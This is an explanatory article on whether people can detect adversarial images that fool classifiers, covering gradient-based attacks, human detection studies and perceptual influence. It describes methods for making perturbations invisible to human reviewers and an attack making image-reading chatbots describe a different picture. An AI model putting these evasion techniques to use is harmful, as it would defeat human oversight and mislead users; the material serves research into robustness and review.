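# Whether humans can spot adversarial inputs that fool machine classifiers

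## What is an adversarial input, and what counts as spotting one?

An adversarial input is an image, a text or a sound that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "panda" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first such attacks on spam filters to 2004, and the first effective ones on neural networks to 2013, when two groups worked out the method independently. Researchers have since published many defences that are built into the model, but stronger attacks have broken most of them.

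An obvious alternative is to have a person work alongside the machine, on the ground that people are robust where models are brittle. An article in IEEE Spectrum calls human performance "strongly robust to adversarial attacks against AIs", because people can tell a turtle from a rifle whatever noise someone adds to the picture, and they treat tape on a stop sign as an annoyance. It recommends keeping humans in the loop (approving decisions) or on it (watching, and able to step in) wherever they can take part directly, so that someone will "hopefully" recognise that an attack has occurred and steer the system back. LASR, a British laboratory for AI security, is more doubtful, because people overseeing a system cannot catch an attack they cannot see.

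Both could be right. The turtle argument is about recognizing what a picture shows, but catching an attack takes more than that. A person who sees a normal-looking turtle has no reason to suspect that the machine has labelled it a rifle. The workshop paper *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* describes human analysis as relatively unexplored in this field. Part of the difficulty is that "spotting an attack" can mean several things, which are easier to separate once we know what the attacker does.

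### How an attacker finds a perturbation

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 values, each running from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). The classifier passes them through layers of arithmetic and ends with one score for each label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the field's name for these scores, logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

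$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. If the score for "truck" rises by one point relative to the score for "bear", the odds of truck against bear rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

Slightly raising the red value of a single pixel shifts all the probabilities slightly. The gradient lists the direction and strength of this effect for each of the image's 150,528 values. In training, engineers hold the images fixed and use gradients to adjust the model's internal weights so that it makes fewer errors. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image until the model makes an error. The same algorithm computes both kinds of gradient efficiently.

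*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct label, pushing the classifier toward any wrong label. A targeted attack raises the probability of one wrong label that the attacker has picked, such as "truck" for an image of a bear.

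Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the targeted version as a search for the smallest sufficient change. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wanted label $l$, find the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $m$ is the number of values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, and Szegedy and colleagues settled for an approximation that trades the size of $r$ against the classifier's remaining error on label $l$. In one of their figures a set of different photographs, each changed by an amount that is hard to see, all come out as "ostrich".

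Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster route, the fast gradient sign method. It fixes the size of the change in advance and takes one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training reduces, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value in the image moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever increases the loss. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. A targeted attack instead computes the loss for the label the attacker wants and changes the image to reduce it. Later versions are usually more effective because they take many small steps, trimming the total change after each one to keep it within the budget.

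All of this assumes access to the model's internals. Attackers without it can send the model many slightly different inputs and observe its answers. They can also build the perturbation on their own substitute model and rely on transfer, which is when an input made to fool one model also fools another.

### Why a chosen perturbation works and random noise does not

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest classifier there is, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image $x$ changes the score by the weighted sum of the perturbation alone:

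$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

If each change has the same sign as its weight, every term in the last product is positive, so none cancel. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$ (above, $m$ was the count of values), the score grows by $\epsilon m n$.

Take the photograph with 150,528 values, let the average weight have size 0.01, and move each value by 0.008. That is about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale on which image files usually store intensity. The score then shifts by

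$$0.008 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 12$$

Now move each value by the same 0.008 but toss a coin for the direction. Each value contributes plus or minus 0.00008, and most of these contributions cancel. The expected total is zero, and the typical distance from zero grows only with the square root of $n$:

$$0.00008 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03$$

(This treats every weight as having size 0.01. Uneven weights would make the figure somewhat larger without changing the picture.)

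Suppose the score is for "truck", and the classifier initially assigns a probability of 99.9% to "bear" and 0.1% to "truck". A rise of 12 in the score multiplies the odds of "truck" by about 163,000, which raises its probability above 99%. A rise of 0.03 multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The attacker's noise and the random noise are exactly the same size at every pixel and differ only in their arrangement. Noise of this strength is harmless to people, as grainy photographs show, and random noise of this strength is harmless to the linear classifier too.

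The argument also shows why images make good targets. As $n$ grows, the change per pixel stays the same, but the total shift in the score grows. Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of their weakness the linear argument explains, but they behave linearly enough around a given image for the one-step attack to work. In the standard example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with high confidence after a change of 0.007 per value. On that network's internal scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The example also appears in a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

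### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Two measures of size dominate the literature. The first, written $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

The total Euclidean change, $L_2$, squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the root:

$$\|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

Papers also use different scales for pixel values. Carlini and Wagner report both measures for values between 0 and 1, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues give the per-pixel limit on a scale of 0 to 255. A limit of 0.008 on the first scale is about 2 on the second.

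The measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. The perturbation in the linear example has a largest change of 0.008 and a Euclidean size of about 3.1. Turning one black pixel white gives a largest change of 1 but a Euclidean size of 1.7. A person would probably see the white dot first, but that depends on where it falls.

Neither measure matches human perception well. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting a picture produces a large pixel distance but leaves it looking almost the same, while deleting a few important edges can change what people see even though the pixel distance is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness by these measures may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that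 no distance measure matches human judgement perfectly. A small budget therefore limits the attacker, but only tests on people can show what they will notice.

### Perturbed, fooling, semantic and natural inputs

Attackers need not keep their changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise research on defences for focusing on tiny changes to images the model had already labelled correctly, a restriction that few real attackers face. They prefer to define an adversarial input broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. NIST describes image attacks more narrowly, as ones in which people still recognise the original class. The broad definition covers several kinds of image, and a human reviewer's task is quite different for each.

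The panda labelled "gibbon" is a perturbed image, an ordinary photograph plus a small calculated change.

A fooling image is generated from scratch rather than by altering a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixel values, mutated them at random, kept whichever version scored highest for a label, and repeated this over many generations. This kind of search can produce an image that looks like television static but that a network labels "lion" with near certainty. The image has no true label for a reviewer to restore, so the right answer is that it shows none of the things on the list of labels.

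*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) instead allows changes of any size, as long as the object stays the same. The method shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount and leaves brightness unchanged. A quarter turn of the colour wheel, for instance, turns a brown horse on green grass into a green horse on blue grass. Anyone can see that it is still a horse and that the picture has been altered. But the same shift may turn a red car on a grey road into an ordinary green car.

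By their definition, an untouched photograph that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial input with zero perturbation. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs systematically in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from a wildlife website and discarded those that a standard classifier labelled correctly or came close to labelling correctly, which left 8,925. They then filtered for variety in the errors, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones from these by hand. Their collection also includes a swimming alligator. In other pictures of the same scene, classifiers labelled the animal a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Because nobody has altered these photographs, a reviewer who looks for signs of tampering will find none.

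### Four abilities

"Spotting" an adversarial input can mean noticing that someone has altered it, recognising what it really shows, predicting the machine's error, or resisting being swayed towards the same error oneself. A reviewer who looks at the perturbed panda recognises a panda at once, but she may see nothing wrong with the photograph, and she would hardly guess "gibbon" out of a thousand possible labels. The attack has failed if her job is to label images herself, but it has succeeded if her job is to flag attacks.

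Whether a reviewer notices a change depends heavily on what they can compare the image with. Gilmer and colleagues use "indistinguishable" only for changes that people cannot detect when comparing the image with the original, which a reviewer in a working system seldom has. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) account for this harder case, judging without the original, in their formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, their name for a semantic one. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must give it a different label, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks must stay within a set tolerance of their rating for untouched images from the same source. The last condition is independent of the other two, so the green horse can easily meet the first and would presumably still fail the last.

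Noticing that an input has been altered may also do nothing to stop the attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or re-films the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers can see that the picture has changed, but they do not mind because they want to watch the fight.

A person can make a strong prediction of the error by naming the wrong label, "gibbon", or a weak one by saying only that the machine will probably get the image wrong. The weak prediction would be enough to decide which cases deserve a second look. It is also the only warning available for the alligator image, which has no tampering to find.

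Resistance is harder to observe, because a person can give the right answer and still be influenced by the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a perturbed image as carrying a predominant signal, the panda, and a subordinate one, the perturbation. The machine follows the subordinate signal. Someone who answers "panda" every time might still lean towards "gibbon" if asked which of two copies looks more like a gibbon, although people are usually assumed to be unaffected by the perturbation. Wiyatno and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, even to someone who has measured them. A reviewer could likewise know that an image has been doctored and still be swayed by it. Their review would then be a less useful check on the classifier, because it would tend to err in the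 same direction.

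## Can people see that an image has been altered?

How often people notice that an image has been altered depends heavily on how the experimenter asks, which is one reason published detection rates range from 4% to 95%. For example, a person who sees nothing wrong with the panda image that a classifier labels "gibbon" might become more suspicious if told that half the images in the set had been altered.

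### How to measure noticing

In the simplest design, which is closest to a real reviewer's job, a person sees one image at a time and judges whether it is altered or clean. In other designs, the person sees two images side by side and says which one is altered, or whether the two are identical. This is easier because the person can look for differences without knowing what the original should look like. A rating scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" also records mild suspicion, which a yes-or-no answer does not.

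The hit rate is the share of altered images that people call altered, and the false alarm rate is the share of untouched images that they call altered. Both are needed to judge whether people can see the alterations, because someone who calls every image altered has a hit rate of 100%.

Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose every image arouses some amount of suspicion, which varies from image to image along a bell curve, and altered images have the same curve shifted upwards. The viewer says "altered" whenever the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Then d′ is the size of the shift, counted in standard deviations:

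$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2.05. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell altered images from clean ones. A viewer who calls images altered more readily has more hits and more false alarms, but the same d′.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report both rates. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, targets chatbots that accept images and makes them describe a different picture from the one people see. Viewers labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, viewers flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones:

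$$d' = z(0.42) - z(0.02) = -0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85$$

With a budget of 8 they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones:

$$d' = z(0.274) - z(0.069) = -0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88$$

The hit rate fell by about a third, but sensitivity fell by half, because viewers also became more likely to suspect clean images.

The calculation also changes the interpretation of the first result. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the altered images passed human inspection at a budget of 16. But these viewers were very cautious and flagged an image only when they were nearly sure. With the same sensitivity and a threshold halfway between the two curves, they would have caught 82% of the altered images but also flagged 18% of the clean ones. The exact value of d′ is uncertain because the 2% false alarm rate, over 25 clean images, amounts to half an image per viewer. A false alarm rate of 4%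 would have lowered d′ to 1.55.

### SCOOTER: six attacks and 346 viewers

Fazlija and colleagues ran a much larger test with SCOOTER, their framework for studies of this kind. They recruited 346 people online and tested six attacks that make semantic adversarial inputs. Three change colours. SemAdv is the hue and saturation shift that turns a brown horse green, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to repaint the photograph.

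Participants first took a colour-vision test and read a guide to filters, recolouring, noise and other edits. They then had to pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. In the main task, each person rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The classifier had misclassified all of the altered images. Six further images served as attention checks.

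| Attack | Share of attempts that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, untouched | Share of altered images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |

To decide whether an attack counts as invisible, Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two averages. If it finds none, the images may look alike, or the study may have been too small to tell. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than some margin, and the attack passes only if the data rule this out. Here the margin was 0.2 rating points. Writing $\Delta$ for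 the mean rating of untouched images minus that of altered ones, the data had to rule out both

$$\Delta < -0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta > 0.2$$

Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin from a simulation. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from the data on each colour attack and found that the average rating of the unaltered images could vary by nearly 0.2 in either direction, depending only on who was in the group. A gap smaller than that is hard to distinguish from the effect of having different participants.

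All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The gaps ranged from 1.11 points for AdvPP to 2.72 for NCF, on a scale that spans four points. A small study can fail an equivalence test even when people see no difference, but gaps five to fourteen times the equivalence margin make that explanation very unlikely. These are gaps between average ratings, though, and AdvPP's average of −0.52 lies between "unsure" and "probably modified", so many individual AdvPP images must have passed as real.

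AdvPP makes subtle changes and fooled the classifier in 8% of attempts, while NCF fooled it in 92% but used colours that almost nobody took for real. In Fazlija and colleagues' figures for six attacks, those that fooled the classifier more often were generally easier for people to see. If we rank the attacks by success and by how real their images looked, the correlation is −0.83, though six attacks are too few to be confident of this. They conclude only that an attack's success does not correlate with its invisibility.

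The better attacks also made people doubt genuine photographs. Untouched images scored 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA, compared with about 0.9 to 1.0 in the other four experiments. Participants in these two experiments also spent more than 8 seconds on each image, compared with about 6 in the others. Reviewers who know that some images may contain well-hidden changes will presumably raise more false alarms.

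GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model from 2024, rated the same images one at a time under similar instructions. It gave 96% of the untouched photographs a positive rating, meaning "real", and flagged about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It did worse on the two attacks that people also found harder. Its average rating for AdvPP images was +0.50, while the human average was −0.52. People were better than this model at spotting the subtlest changes.

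### Why the altered images were so visible

The classifier under attack was a robust model, trained on attacked images to resist changes of up to 4 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. Fazlija and colleagues chose it as a harder and more realistic test. But fooling it takes larger changes than fooling an ordinary classifier, and larger changes of the same kind are generally easier to see. The NCF and cAdv images in SCOOTER look cruder than the samples in the papers that introduced these attacks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the robust model may be responsible, or that the samples in the original papers may have been chosen to look good.

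SCOOTER also tested the altered images on four ordinary classifiers and found almost no relation between how real an image looked and how many of the classifiers it fooled. The paper takes this as a sign that the visibility of the changes is not specific to one model. But these images had already been altered enough to fool the robust model, and an attacker who only needed to fool an ordinary classifier could have altered them less. SCOOTER is therefore good evidence that people can see the changes these six attacks must make to fool a robust classifier, but weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

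A seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, tested an attack that looks for the smallest change to each image that will fool a model, and relies on that change transferring to other models. Only 108 of 2,966 attempts fooled the robust model. The altered images averaged −0.52 and the untouched ones 0.49, so this attack also failed the equivalence test.

The conditions also made alterations easier to notice. Participants knew that they were looking for edits, had just practised, and saw altered images half the time, whereas real attacks are far rarer. Screening with the practice pairs had removed more than a hundred people who were worse at the task, although including seven of them in the cAdv results barely changed the averages. The unaltered photographs were also unusually clean. For 553 of the 1,000 kinds of object, Fazlija and colleagues cropped, replaced or dropped at least one of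 their first three candidate photographs, for reasons such as watermarks, filters and coloured borders. A reviewer of ordinary web images who flagged everything that looked edited would flag many harmless pictures.

### Smaller studies by the inventors of attacks

People who invent an attack usually want to show that it is hard to see, and their user studies are mostly small. Zhao and colleagues describe their own study as small, and report ten groups of viewers without giving the number of people in each. They conclude that their perturbations remain hard to detect, whereas Fazlija and colleagues conclude that people can easily tell altered images from real ones, but their results are closer than these conclusions suggest. Across all six SCOOTER attacks, the average gap between ratings of real and altered images was 2.1 points and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the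 gap was roughly 1.7 standard deviations. This only roughly approximates d′, because a five-point scale cuts off extreme answers, but it is close to the d′ of 1.85 for M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 16.

In a second study, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks. Ten participants each saw 40 images, were told that exactly half were altered, and were asked to select those 20. All 40 were actually altered, ten by each attack. Participants picked 84% of the images from the most visible attack and 32% of those from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, the four rates would average 50% no matter what people could see. The rates can therefore be used to rank the attacks, but not to estimate how often people would notice M-Attack-V2.

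*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) presents an attack that changes only a square patch covering 14% of the image and is designed to blend the patch into its surroundings. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 attacked images, each next to a clean one. Ten of the attacked images used the new method, and ten used an older kind of patch attack. Participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They correctly identified 94.5% of the older patches and 4.2% of the new ones (about 12 of 280 answers).

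All of these viewers had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their low score. They could also compare the two images directly. But someone who picked left or right at random would have scored 50%, so the 4.2% mainly reflects how often people chose "both look clean". The older patches were obvious and may have taught viewers to expect something equally obvious. Making them choose left or right would have shown whether they had any sense of which image was altered. The study also included no pairs in which both images were clean, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate or a d′, and the paper does not explain how the 20 pairs were chosen.

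### Why pixel distance predicts visibility poorly

Viewers found the older patch 94.5% of the time, even though it could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They found the new patch, which had no such limit, 4.2% of the time. M-Attack-V2 had the same limit as the older patch but spread its changes over the whole image, and viewers who saw one image at a time flagged 42% of the altered images. Differences in procedure account for some of the variation in these rates, but not for the gap between the two patches, which the same people viewed in the same study.

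In a more direct check, Fazlija and colleagues' SCOOTER compares the average human rating of each altered image with 15 automatic measures of how much it differs from its original. On the NCF images, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is just the squared pixel distance on a logarithmic scale, matched the human ratings best. Even so, its correlation with them was only 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, reached a correlation of 0.46 on the SemAdv images but only about zero on the cAdv images.

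Part of the explanation is that variation already in the picture can hide a change. A few dark specks stand out against a clear sky but blend into gravel, even though the pixel distance is the same in both cases. An attacker can exploit this by putting changes in busy areas, because a classifier adds up evidence from across the image and the location of that evidence makes little difference.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, turned this into a method. Around each pixel they sorted the grey values into bins and computed the entropy, a measure of how varied the neighbourhood is:

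$$S = -\sum_p p \log p$$

where $p$ is the share of nearby pixels in each bin. If all of them fall into one bin, as in a flat sky, $S$ is 0. If they spread evenly over 16 bins, it is 4 (with logarithms to base 2). The attack then changes only pixels where $S$ is high. It must change those pixels more than a uniform attack would, since it has fewer to work with.

To test it, they showed 35 people 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and asked whether the two images were identical. Some pairs were identical, which allowed a check for false alarms that the patch study lacks. Participants almost always recognised these pairs. They answered "identical" much more often for the hidden attack than for the standard one, although both made the classifier at least 99% confident in the wrong label. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025)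 alter portraits to protect them from face-swapping software. They likewise weaken their noise in smooth areas because it shows more there.

Dutta and Zhang apply the same principle to their patch, with two refinements. First, they measure how much the pixels vary horizontally and vertically, and use the smaller figure. Along a clean vertical edge, such as the side of a door, brightness jumps from left to right but hardly changes from top to bottom. The smaller figure is therefore low, so the method avoids the edge, where people would notice a disturbance. Second, their update rule makes pixels lighter or darker while keeping their basic colour. When they replaced this rule with a standard one that treats red, green and blue separately, the attack succeeded slightly more often but became much easier to see. They attribute most of the patch's invisibility to the rule.

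### What people notice and what they miss

Colour is the most reliable sign of an attack. NCF often cast an unnatural tint over the whole picture and had the worst average rating of the six attacks, even though it draws its colours from a library of realistic ones. Its rationale is that some things, such as walls, can plausibly be almost any colour. cAdv, which adds patches of colour, was rated almost as badly. SemAdv, the simplest attack, was rated better than both, apparently because its images tended towards a dull grey.

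People also notice damage to things whose normal appearance they know well. DiffAttack mostly disturbed edges in the background, but it left some surfaces unrealistically smooth and sometimes mangled written words. ACA produced in effect a new picture, with an abstract-looking main object and little detail in the background. Noise shows up as a visible pattern on plain areas.

People are much more likely to miss faint noise spread over the whole image or brightness changes within busy texture. AdvPP, which slightly sharpens edges and distorts parts of the background, is somewhere in between.

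How often these less visible changes fool a model depends on the model. They seldom worked against SCOOTER's robust model. M-Attack-V2 with a budget of 8, where viewers' d′ was only 0.88, succeeded on 44% of images against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and on 98% against xAI's Grok 4.7.

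## Do perturbations made for machines also sway people?

A reviewer who doesn't notice a perturbation can still judge the image correctly if the perturbation doesn't change what she sees. Researchers long assumed that these perturbations don't affect what people see, and an early test on people seemed to support this.

### People keep the original label

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a network that classifies 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. Their attack makes a few large changes, turning the pixels that most influence the network up to full brightness. In 97% of attempts, the network classified the altered picture as the digit the attackers had chosen. The attack changed 32 pixels on average, about 4% of the picture.

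They then recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one. With unaltered pictures, people recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of the 784), they still recognised 95% as digits and named about 90% correctly. Above that level, correct answers fell to 71%. Nearly all the successful attacks were below that level, so a person would have read most of the altered digits correctly.

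The drop from 95% to 90% is harder to interpret, because bright dots scattered over a small digit make it less legible even if they weren't placed to fool a network. It would be more interesting if people also answered "9" when shown a 4 that the network labelled 9, but Papernot and colleagues did not check whether people's wrong answers matched the network's.

### A glimpse of a perturbed image

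Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, went looking for such a pull. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so they had to rely on transfer. They improved their chances by attacking ten networks at once, combining the probabilities $P_k$ that the networks gave to a label $y$ like this:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y)\right)$$

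This kind of average falls sharply if even one network gives a very low probability. If nine networks give "cat" a probability of 90% and the tenth gives it 0.01%, the ordinary average is 81%, but this one is only 36% (before rescaling). The change to the image therefore has to work on all ten networks, which makes it more likely to work on an eleventh system too.

They also placed a layer in front of the networks that blurs the picture more strongly away from its centre. Human eyes see sharply only near the centre of gaze, so without the blur the attack could have relied on fine detail that no viewer would pick up.

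The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each and interrupted the brain's processing of the image. Vision scientists think this mostly leaves the first sweep of signals through the visual system, which resembles the one-way flow through a neural network. Interrupting the processing also makes people make mistakes on ordinary photographs, so even a small extra influence can show up in the error rate.

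In each session, participants chose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. People could see noise of that strength, but with enough time they could still tell what the picture showed.

Any visible noise might make people less accurate, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same size, contrast and texture as the original and differs only in how it lines up with the picture. Flipping almost completely disables the attack on machines. On two networks that were not used to make the perturbations, the upright version produced the target label for 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the pair of answers, and the flipped version did so for at most 1.5%. If people also do worse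 with the upright version than with the flipped one, noise alone cannot be the reason.

Most participants were less accurate with the upright version: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues report an average rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, but they include the same data as the first of their five experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on this point. The task was hard even at baseline. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) report in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that people chose correctly only about 75% of the time at baseline, when guessing would have given 50%.

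The flipped control does not rule out another explanation. The upright perturbation may hide the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped one falls on the background. People would then make more mistakes with the upright perturbation without being drawn towards "cat", because anyone who cannot make out the dog and has only two answers to choose from will say "cat" half the time.

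In a further condition, Elsayed and colleagues took photographs of something else, such as an airplane, and perturbed them towards "dog" or "cat" with a slightly larger budget of 40. Participants still had to answer "dog" or "cat", although both were wrong. They chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs. Elsayed (2021) explained in the talk *Adversarial examples for humans* that this preference was stronger in quick answers. The preference is better evidence of a pull towards the machine's label than the rise in errors is, because hiding parts of an airplane gives nobody a reason to choose one animal over the other.

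More viewing time weakens the effect. Four of six people who glimpsed one perturbed spider called it a snake, but none of the 13 who could study it did. In slides about the study, Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit, and found that some of the effect remained. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They concede that hidden features may explain part of the original result, since people with unlimited time still do slightly worse.

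### Comparing two copies of one photograph

Elsayed acknowledged in the talk that the first study had needed a very brief display and perturbations far larger than those needed to fool machines. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore changed the task in their Experiments 2 to 4. People saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The pictures stayed on the screen until they answered. About 390 people took part in each experiment, and the perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

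| Experiment | Photograph | First copy | Second copy | Choices in the direction the networks predicted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | Perturbed to raise the networks' confidence in "cat" | Perturbed to lower it | 53–55% |
| 3 | Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| 4 | Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

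(Cats are only one example; each experiment used four categories or pairs of categories.)

People favored the predicted copy more as the perturbation budget grew, and even at the smallest budget, 2, they chose it 52% of the time in Experiment 4. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

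Experiments 2 and 3 each have a weakness. In Experiment 2, raising a network's confidence in "cat" might sharpen a photograph of a cat, and people might prefer the sharper copy. In Experiment 3, people might pick whichever copy looks more distorted. A follow-up test found that the copies perturbed towards the target did look more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.

Experiment 4 deals with both problems by changing the question but not the pictures. Participants chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or stranger copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other, and so score 50% overall.

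It is less clear what people were picking up. The four pairs in Experiment 4 each set an animal against an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. In his talk, Elsayed said an earlier version with cats and dogs gave only a small, unreliable effect, and he suggested that the two animals share too many features. Elsayed and Mozer write that a perturbed vase may carry "a hint of cat", but the results would fit a hint of animal just as well. Participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, and some may have tried to guess what a machine would choose, though a perturbation budget of 2 gave them very little information.

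### Why the paired test picks up such a weak influence

Sensitivity, d′, can be calculated for a choice between two images as well. If $p$ is the share of choices in the predicted direction, then

$$d' = \sqrt{2} \; z(p)$$

where $z$ is the same function as in the earlier formula for d′. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the viewer's impressions of both images vary at random, which makes the comparison noisier than a single impression. For the 52% in Experiment 4,

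$$d' = \sqrt{2} \times 0.05 = 0.07$$

The perturbation shifts people's impression of "cat" by about 7% of its ordinary random variation. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations picked the predicted copy 85.3% of the time, a d′ of about 1.5, which is about twenty times the shift in people. Inattentive participants account for a little of the gap, since anyone who clicks without looking scores 50% on average.

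Suppose someone sees a single photograph of a vase and has to say whether it shows a vase or a cat. If her impression lies four standard deviations on the "vase" side of the line, she says "cat" by mistake about 3 times in 100,000. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations towards "cat" raises that to about 4 times in 100,000, a change no practical experiment could detect. In the paired test, both copies show the same vase and differ only in their perturbations. The vase gives her no reason to prefer either copy, so a shift of 0.07 moves her choices from 50% to 52%.

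A result of 52% is still only one more choice in fifty than chance would give, and it takes many choices to detect so small an effect. If the trials were evenly divided among the four budgets, Experiment 4 collected about 9,300 choices at each. With that many coin tosses, the share of heads would fall within about one percentage point of 50% in 19 cases out of 20, so 52% is unlikely to be luck.

The same arithmetic shows why a brief display makes the influence easier to detect. If people can barely see the picture and already get 25% of answers wrong, a shift of 0.07 raises the error rate to about 27%. The same shift has a negligible effect when people can see the picture clearly.

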